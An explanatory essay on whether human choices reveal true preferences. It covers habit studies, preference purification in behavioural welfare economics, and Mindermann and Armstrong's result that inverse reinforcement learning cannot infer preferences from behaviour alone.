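A strike on the London Underground provides evidence that does not depend on people's own accounts of their behaviour. On 5 and 6 February 2014, it closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time, so many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel records to see what the commuters did when the stations reopened. About one in 20 kept their new route, according to the researchers' summary, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015).

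These commuters could have taken the new route before the strike. If they preferred it once they had tried it, their old route wasn't the best one by their own standards, although they had probably travelled on it many times. Daily practice may not make a commuter as good at choosing routes as Friedman's billiard player is at choosing shots, because a person who takes the same route every day learns nothing about the others.

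This doesn't show that commuters choose their route without planning. A planner with false beliefs would make the same mistake, and the Underground map encourages such beliefs because it shows how stations connect but not how far apart they are. Larcom and colleagues mention that many people take the train between Covent Garden and Leicester Square, which are only 260 metres apart. Commuters were more likely to change their route for good if they lived where the map was more distorted.

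But a good planner would also consider what she might learn by trying another route. Suppose a woman's usual journey takes 35 minutes. She thinks that another route probably takes 40 minutes, but that there is a one in ten chance that it takes only 30. If she tries it once, she should expect to lose

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 minutes

If the route turns out to be faster, she will save 5 minutes on every later journey. Over 200 journeys, the expected saving is

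0.1 × 5 × 200 = 100 minutes

She should therefore try it. Larcom and colleagues similarly doubt that the cost of searching for a better route alone explains the commuters' behaviour, and think that people experiment too little. Habit could be one reason, because someone who walks to the same platform every morning without thinking never asks whether another route might be faster. The travel records can't show how often this happens.

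### Why people think they did it

When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tasted good. But taste doesn't explain why frequent eaters ate so much stale popcorn.

Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, tested whether people overlook their habits more generally. Students said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. The researchers then tracked the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week (USC Dornsife, *Wake up and smell the habit*). The students did drink more coffee when tired, but habit predicted their coffee drinking equally well.

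The researchers also ran an online experiment on helping a stranger, with 809 adults. In an article for CNN (2022), they explain that people who were reluctant to help blamed their mood and overlooked habit. Across the two studies, habit predicted behaviour at least as well as moods and feelings did. People made the same mistake when the researchers paid them for accurate answers and when they explained other people's behaviour.

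Past behaviour can predict future behaviour without causing it. A student who drank coffee every morning last week may drink it again this week because she still likes it. The psychologist Icek Ajzen argued in 2002 that past behaviour predicts future behaviour when researchers haven't measured people's intentions well. Wood and colleagues replied that past behaviour is the better predictor when people have often done something in the same setting, while intentions are the better predictor when the action or setting is new. We would expect this pattern if repetition creates habits, but people's liking for an activity may also stay the same when their surroundings do, so the reply doesn't fully answer Ajzen's objection.

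If people misjudge the causes of their behaviour, we should be careful about building a utility function from the reasons they give. Suppose a man says he drinks coffee at eleven because he is tired. We might give alertness a high value in his utility function and predict that he will skip the coffee after a good night's sleep. But if he drinks it out of habit, he will probably have it anyway.

Asking people what they want can still be useful. The woman with the candle could be right that she wants light, even if she is wrong that she flicked the switch to get it. People are more likely to be right about what they want than about why they acted, because they can say what they want without knowing what caused a particular movement. But even these answers can depend on habit. Wood and colleagues suggest that people work out their intentions partly from what they usually do. If so, some of the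 76 per cent of actions that people called intended may have seemed intended only because they were familiar.

### Habits that serve earlier goals

One reply to this evidence is that habits mostly get people what they want. Rebar points out that people wouldn't make the effort to repeat an action if it served no purpose. A commuter may always stand at the same spot on the platform without thinking, but she may have chosen that spot because it helps her find a seat.

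In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (2021), Wood, Mazar and Neal accept that habits often serve goals but argue that habits do not depend on goals. Someone who puts on her seat belt out of habit is safer for it, but she may not think about safety, even unconsciously, each time she does so.

Other psychologists go further and claim that goals drive every action, including habits. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska give the example of a professor who tries to enter his building by the usual door, although he knows it is closed for renovation. On their view, he has a leftover goal of using that door. Wood, Mazar and Neal object that nobody could refute this claim. However many goals researchers ruled out, a defender could suggest another. The leftover goal has the same defect as a utility function fitted after the fact, unless it predicts something else the professor will do. For example,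 if he wants to use the old door, he should be willing to go out of his way to use it even when someone reminds him that another is open.

The more modest reply, that habits usually serve goals people chose earlier, mainly supports the prediction claim. If a woman chose her route to work because it was quick, a utility function that ranks quicker routes higher will predict her route as long as it remains the quickest. The reply doesn't support the mechanism claim for actions that start from habit. She may have compared routes when she took the job, but that doesn't mean she compares them every morning. The defence that thinking takes effort doesn't support the mechanism claim for these actions either.

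The reply also gives some support to the latent-preference claim, because a person's habits may be evidence of what she wanted when she formed them. But she may want something else now. Suppose a father started taking a longer route to work to drop his son at school. His son left home years ago, but the father still takes that route. If we inferred his preferences from it, we would wrongly conclude that he likes long drives.

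## Recovering a person's true preferences from imperfect choices

If habits like the father's drive to work hide what people want, we might still find a coherent utility function by looking only at the part of the brain that plans, as Luke Muehlhauser suggested on LessWrong in 2012.

Muehlhauser relied on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes three systems that assign values to a person's options: planning, stored values and Pavlovian reactions. If the systems assign conflicting values and all influence what she does, her choices may not fit any utility function. Muehlhauser thought stored values and Pavlovian reactions evolved because forecasting the results of every action would take too much computation. When we think carefully, we might reject the values those two systems assign and accept only the planning system's values as our own.

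The proposal fits the case of the woman with the dead light switch, whose planning system predicts that flicking it won't turn on the light. But Muehlhauser wrote that nobody yet knew how the three systems interact, or whether the planning system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

### Love and friendship in the wrong system

Muehlhauser hoped his idea would help with a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a powerful AI to do what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. The AI's task would be much easier if it had to consult only one of the three brain systems. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea because it was so convenient. He raised the possibility that love and friendship would turn out to be in the other two systems.

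Suppose a woman phones her brother every Sunday. She picks up the phone at six without thinking, she feels warmth when she hears his voice, and she wants him to get over his divorce. A version of her that only planned would still want him to recover, but might work out that a text would cheer him up almost as much as a call. It isn't obvious that this version's preferences would be closer to her true ones.

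Her planning system may value the warmth she will feel when her brother answers, as a defender of Muehlhauser could argue, but then her utility function depends on a reaction that Muehlhauser proposed to leave out.

One commenter on the post pointed out that natural selection could only act on what the three systems do together. The planning system might therefore value something too little, because another system has always made up the difference. For example, a father's planning system might give comforting his crying baby a value of 5, while a built-in reaction to the crying adds 15. Without the reaction, he would finish a film worth 8 to him before going upstairs. Another commenter worried that much of our fun comes from instinctive actions, so we might not enjoy a world that matched our plans. The reply was that we would probably also want to alter our minds so that we enjoyed getting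 what we planned for.

Even without the other two systems, the planning system might not be coherent. A man might value a job at a bank more on some days and a job at a school more on others, even though he is planning every time. The disease problem also suggests this. Few people have practised choosing programmes to save 600 lives, so habit is unlikely to explain why the wording changes their answers. Someone could blame a Pavlovian reaction to the word "die", but they would need evidence that people answer consistently without this reaction, and shouldn't assume it just because a planner ought to be consistent.

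Neuroscience experiments can show which system produced an act, but Muehlhauser trusted the planning system because he thought we would endorse its recommendations after reflection. One commenter thought we would instead reject most of what all three systems recommend.

### Removing the mistakes

When economists use people's choices to judge what is good for them, they usually assume that a person is better off when she gets what she prefers, and that her choices reveal her preferences. This doesn't work well if she chooses differently when the wording of the question changes. Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what she would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

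In the best-known example, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever food is at the front of the counter. The manager has to put something there, and they recommend the arrangement that makes customers better off by the customers' own judgement. They define a bad decision as one that a person wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

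Purification can be uncontroversial. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that people who buy the same electricity from a more expensive supplier are probably making a mistake, because they would rather pay less. Beliefs can also be easy to correct. Suppose a man at a roulette table would rather have a chance of winning £10 on red than on black, because black has just come up five times in a row. If we assume that he only wants the money, we can infer that he thinks red is more likely. We know that past spins don't affect the next one, so we can work out what he would choose if he knew it too. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have proposed a method of this kind.

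It is harder to correct how people weigh gains and losses. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting prospect theory to the answers and then removing the parts of the theory they regard as bias, including the extra weight on losses.

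For example, suppose a woman turns down an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100. If we use the 1992 estimates for prospect theory and weight both results equally, the bet is worth

0.5 × 150^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −24

To purify her preference, we replace the 2.25 with 1:

0.5 × 150^0.88 − 0.5 × 100^0.88 ≈ 12

According to the purified function, she really wants the bet. This would correct a mistake if she had turned the bet down because she misunderstood it. But she may simply hate losing £100, in which case we have replaced her preference with someone else's.

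### A rational agent in a psychological shell

Infante and colleagues argue that we often can't tell which of two inconsistent choices is the mistake. They describe a 1990 experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Those who already had the mug and could sell it gave a median price of $7.12. Those who could choose between the mug and money gave a median of $3.12, although both groups could leave with either the mug or money. It may be irrational to value the mug differently in the two cases, but that doesn't make either price wrong.

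In another experiment, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, whatever time the snack was due to arrive. The psychology is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether a worker truly wants an apple or a Mars bar.

According to Infante and colleagues, preference purification treats a person as if a perfectly rational agent lived inside her, surrounded by a shell of ordinary psychology. The shell gives the agent faulty information and interferes with its decisions, so economists try to work out what the agent wants despite the shell. Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a person would have coherent preferences if she made no errors, and that nobody has explained what kind of reasoning would produce them. They don't claim that anyone literally believes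 in such an agent.

They test this assumption with a man called Joe, who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine how much health matters compared with pleasure. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without making any error of reasoning, and his choices would be as inconsistent as Joe's.

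A defender could identify the inner agent with Kahneman's System 2, which is slow, reflective thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking probably evolved later than fast thinking and helps it with difficult problems, so we have no particular reason to expect that slow thinking could produce a full set of preferences alone. This is also a good objection to Muehlhauser's proposal, because a planning system that evolved alongside the other two systems may need them to form preferences.

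People do sometimes correct their own preferences by thinking about them. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, wrote about how he responded to two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. We can set them out as lotteries with 100 tickets, as Savage did:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
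| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Before Savage saw the choices in this table, he preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. These preferences violate the independence axiom. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize under both gambles, so only the first 11 tickets should matter, and for those tickets the two pairs are identical. After seeing the table, Savage concluded that he had made a mistake and switched to gamble 3.

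His change of mind supports the idea that reflection can remove errors. But he could have become consistent by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 instead, and the axioms don't favour either change. He may have discovered what he had wanted all along, or he may have formed a new preference because he wanted to obey his own theory.

### Joe at the mirror

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.) Suppose someone cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for her, and deeply regrets bingeing on sweets. Hausman thinks we can conclude that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were thinking rationally. We infer this from what she herself cares about, without assuming that an inner agent has already weighed everything up.

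Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered by adding to the story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people shouldn't always stick to their resolutions. In the cafeteria, he looks at the cake and decides that this is a good day to be spontaneous. Later, he notices his waistline in a mirror and regrets the cake. But if he had left his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he might have regretted not being able to buy the cake.

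To say that Joe truly prefers fruit, we would have to trust Joe at the mirror over Joe at the counter. We could ask him which is closer to his true self, but his answer might also depend on where we asked. Infante and colleagues conclude that we have no general reason to expect people to have latent preferences that stay the same in every context. An article on LSE's blog similarly argues that desires for health or for tasty food are vague, and that a person may have several acceptable ways of balancing them. Without specific evidence of a mistake, such as a false belief, we shouldn't assume that either of two inconsistent choices is wrong.

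Hausman and his critics are describing different people, and we could find out which description fits Joe. If he says at the counter, with the cake in his hand, that he wishes he didn't want it, then he takes the same view there as at the mirror, and the latent-preference claim would be plausible for this choice. If he sincerely thinks it is a good day for cake, the claim would be much less plausible.

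*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) offers another answer to Joe's case, based on preferences that come from a person's values and on agents who stick to their plans. If Joe has resolved to eat fruit at lunch, we have a reason to favour the mirror. But he still has to decide whether this is an occasion for keeping his resolution, and in the story he decides at the counter that it isn't.

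### The nearest consistent person

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing two senses of rationality. A person is rational in the first sense if she reaches her preferences through the right kind of reasoning. This idea leads to the search for an inner agent that reasons correctly. She is rational in the second sense, which philosophers call structural rationality, if her beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she came to have them.

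Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if she were structurally rational but otherwise as much like her actual self as possible. For example, a woman might intend to stay healthy and believe that this requires choosing fruit over cake and that the choice is up to her. If she still intends to take the cake, she is not structurally rational, because her attitudes don't fit together. We can repair this by changing her intention to taking the fruit, so her purified preference is for fruit.

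This avoids the need for the inner agent, because we compare the woman with a standard outside her. But we could also make her consistent by removing her intention to stay healthy. Beck would need a way to measure which change is smaller, and says this still needs a lot of work.

Sometimes no measure of this kind would help. The man in the money-pump example prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum, and a plum to an apple. We can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences:

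| Preference we reverse | His ranking afterwards |
|---|---|
| Plum over apple | Apple, pear, plum |
| Apple over pear | Pear, plum, apple |
| Pear over plum | Plum, apple, pear |

If each reversal counts as one change, all three rankings are equally close to his actual preferences, and each has a different fruit at the top. Beck recognises this problem, and part of the proposed answer is to treat purified preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person and combine them with common sense about what makes lives go well. This may help a cafeteria manager decide where to put the cake. It gives less support to the latent-preference claim, because the preferences of a consistent person who resembles Joe need not be preferences that Joe already has.

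Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If latent preferences are actual mental states, a person whose choices are inconsistent must be acting against her own better judgement. This is implausible for someone like Savage, who was not struggling with temptation when he chose gamble 4. If latent preferences are only those she would have in better circumstances, they may be irrelevant to what she wants now. Someone who enjoys reading might have no wish to read if she knew everything, but we can't infer that she doesn't really want to read now.

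Thoma proposes starting with a person's more basic desires and treating her preferences between options as conclusions she draws from them. A preference is then mistaken if it results from bad reasoning about how to get what she basically wants. This explains the electricity case well, since the customer wants to pay less and has chosen the wrong supplier. But it doesn't settle Joe's case, because his basic desires for health and pleasure may not determine what he should eat.

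### The woman who always takes the cake

All of these writers have to separate what a person wants from how she pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that we can't do this from behaviour alone. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer people's goals from what they do.

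They describe a person with two parts. One is her utility function, U, which they call a reward function. The other is her decision procedure, D, which turns the utility function into behaviour. It covers all her biases and habits, so it doesn't have to involve any planning. If B is what she would do in every possible situation, then a pair of D and U fits her when

D(U) = B

Suppose a woman always takes the cake when a café offers her cake or fruit. At least three descriptions fit:

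| Description | Utility of cake | Utility of fruit | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest utility |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest utility |
| Creature of habit | Anything | Anything | Take the cake |

The woman who takes cake in the café could be a maximiser who likes it, a minimiser who hates it and always picks what she likes least, or a creature of habit who takes it whatever her tastes are. Nothing she does there rules out the minimiser, which sounds ridiculous only because we already assume that people usually try to get what they want.

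The theorem extends this to all behaviour. For any behaviour and any utility function, there is a decision procedure that produces that behaviour when given that utility function. The proof is very short, because the procedure can ignore the utility function and just produce the behaviour.

This could matter to anyone who wants to help her, such as a friend who orders for her. She ends up 1 unit worse off than she could have been if he orders cake and she is the minimiser, or if he orders fruit and she is the maximiser. If he tosses a coin, she loses half a unit on average in either case. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows more generally that whatever a helper does, some utility function he can't rule out makes the person's loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

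### Why watching her for longer doesn't help

Watching the woman make other choices tells us more about what she will do, but it doesn't favour any of the three descriptions. Suppose the café offers her £5 instead of food, and we see that she prefers the money to the cake and the cake to the fruit. The maximiser now has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the three options, and the minimiser has −2, −1 and 0. The creature of habit needs a longer list of habits. If she refuses stale cake, we can adjust both functions again and add another habit to the list.

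Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her further would teach him nothing. He could predict her perfectly and still not know whether she likes cake. The prediction claim could therefore be true while the latent-preference claim remained undecided.

Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says that she loves cake, she may be a maximiser who values honesty and is telling the truth, or a minimiser who hates lying and is therefore lying. We can use her words as evidence only if we assume that people usually mean what they say.

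This ambiguity is worse than the earlier one, where a shopper's purchases fitted two utility functions. We could tell those functions apart by letting her choose one of the two baskets for free. That test works only because we assume she would take the basket she preferred.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same evidence by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this principle doesn't rule out the minimiser, even though she seems needlessly complicated. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

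Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a woman would do is a million characters long. If we have a utility function and a decision procedure that fit her, we can run them together to reproduce her behaviour. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than a million characters. But we can turn the original program into each of these pairs by adding only a few lines:

- A utility function that gives everything 0, with a procedure that ignores it and follows the program.
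- A utility function that gives 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, with a procedure that takes the highest score.
- A utility function that gives −1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, with a procedure that takes the lowest score.

The second pair is essentially the construction Tyler used to argue that every agent has a utility function. All three pairs are nearly as short as possible, and none of them shows what the woman wants.

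A sensible description of her would also have to separate her mistakes from her tastes. It might have to specify how much an arbitrary number raises what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. If this added 50,000 characters, Occam's razor would favour the three useless descriptions over the sensible one.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue, without proving it, that the sensible description is longer. One of their reasons is that people's judgements about rationality vary so much. Savage thought he had made an error in Allais's problem, but Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study found that people disagreed about which answer was rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If a description of a woman's true preferences depends on who is judging her and what they have just heard, it has to contain information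 that isn't in her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one everyone accepts.

These arguments are reasonable, but someone could still find a short rule. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong have to assume a reasonable language, and there is no generally accepted definition of one.

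Another of their results holds even if the sensible description is the simplest one. If we reverse the sign of a utility function and also reverse the procedure that uses it, the behaviour stays the same, and the program gains only two minus signs. So a description in which all the woman's preferences are reversed would be almost as simple as the sensible one.

Brain recordings give us evidence beyond people's behaviour, and could make the minimiser less plausible as an account of how the brain works. But we might still be unable to tell from them which brain activity expresses a preference. If we treat the extra weight a woman gives to losses as part of her utility function, she was right to turn down the bet on £150, but if it is part of her decision procedure, she turned down a bet she wanted. Neurons that respond more strongly to losses than to gains would fit both descriptions.

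### Assumptions that make inference possible

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we must share some assumptions that we didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions include views about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them. This rules out the minimiser and lets an observer estimate how much better one option is than another, using the model of random error with which Choi and colleagues simulated imperfect choosers.

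However, this assumption turns every regular mistake into a preference. Suppose a woman flicks the light switch on nine out of ten visits to the bathroom during a long power cut. If the observer sets her sensitivity to differences in utility at 1, he will calculate that flicking is worth

ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

units more to her than leaving the switch alone. If she does it out of habit, he will become more confident in this wrong answer the longer he watches.

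An observer can infer preferences more accurately if his model includes particular kinds of mistake. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled biases such as looking only a short way ahead and giving too much weight to the near future. Their method estimates a person's biases and preferences at the same time. For example, suppose a man sets out for a salad bar, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. The next day, he takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who allows only for random error might conclude that the man likes both doughnuts and long walks. One who allows for temptation can explain both days by supposing that the man wants salad but finds it hard to walk past doughnuts.

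This explanation is better, but it still assumes that the man's true preference is what he wanted when he set out, not what he wanted at the shop window. Infante and colleagues would say that his case is the same as Joe's, with the mirror at his front door.

Researchers could also learn a person's decision procedure instead of specifying it themselves. Mindermann and Armstrong describe one early attempt as promising. It starts with a procedure that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. The starting point matters because starting with a procedure that minimises utility could produce a good fit to the person's choices but the opposite preferences.

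Another approach, taken by Lieder and Griffiths, is to assume that people make good use of limited thinking time. Mindermann and Armstrong note that this could explain many biases as sensible behaviour in the environment where humans evolved. But they think the approach would be extremely hard to work out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

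Weaker assumptions can be enough for simple cases. Suppose only that when a person notices what she has done and immediately corrects it, the first act was a mistake. This identifies the error when someone puts a dummy key in her front door and then reaches for the real one, or flicks a dead switch, laughs, and picks up her candle. It doesn't help with Joe, who eats the cake happily and regrets it only when he gets home.

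### Accepting a partial answer

We could also assume less and accept that some questions have no answer, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2007. They discard choices that clearly come from a mistake, such as misunderstanding what is on offer. They then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second in the remaining cases where the first is available.

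Suppose Joe sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit, depending on the display, but never takes a cheese sandwich when either is available. Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks the sandwich last and leaves the cake and the fruit unranked. This isn't the same as giving them equal utility. If they were equal, a 10p discount on the fruit should make Joe choose it every time, but he may still take the cake when it is at the front. So the method doesn't give Joe a complete utility function.

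Thoma and more recent writers defend this approach against the charge that it relies on an inner rational agent. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) argues that people are better off when they satisfy preferences based on accurate information and careful judgement. Like Beck, Fumagalli holds that we can check whether a preference meets these conditions without knowing what mental process produced it. The conditions are less strict than Thaler and Sunstein's because they don't require a person to know everything or be perfectly consistent.

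This answers the objection about inner agents well and makes preference satisfaction a more practical standard for policy. But it narrows the latent-preference claim, since a person may have informed preferences about some things and none about others. Bernheim and Rangel's method also treats a choice that never varies as a preference unless we can show it is a mistake. The father who always takes the long route to work would count as preferring it, even if he would switch as soon as someone asked him why.

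*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) argues that economists should state which values they rely on when they fill such gaps. One possible value is consumer sovereignty, which holds that whatever a person chooses in a given context is best for her in that context. Another is that what is best for her must not depend on irrelevant features of the context. These two values conflict in Joe's case. Under consumer sovereignty, cake is better for him when it is at the front, and fruit is better when the fruit is at the front. If position is irrelevant, the same food is better for him wherever it is placed, so some of his choices are mistakes.

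Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think the value most worth keeping is a weaker one, normative individualism. On this view, one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in all of them. They propose combining this with a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that leaves room for errors. Joe chooses cake in some contexts and fruit in others, so individualism doesn't settle which he should have. It assumes that cake is better for the woman who takes it in every context. This assumption rules out the minimiser, but it also rules out the possibility that a woman takes the cake every day from habit and would have enjoyed the fruit more.
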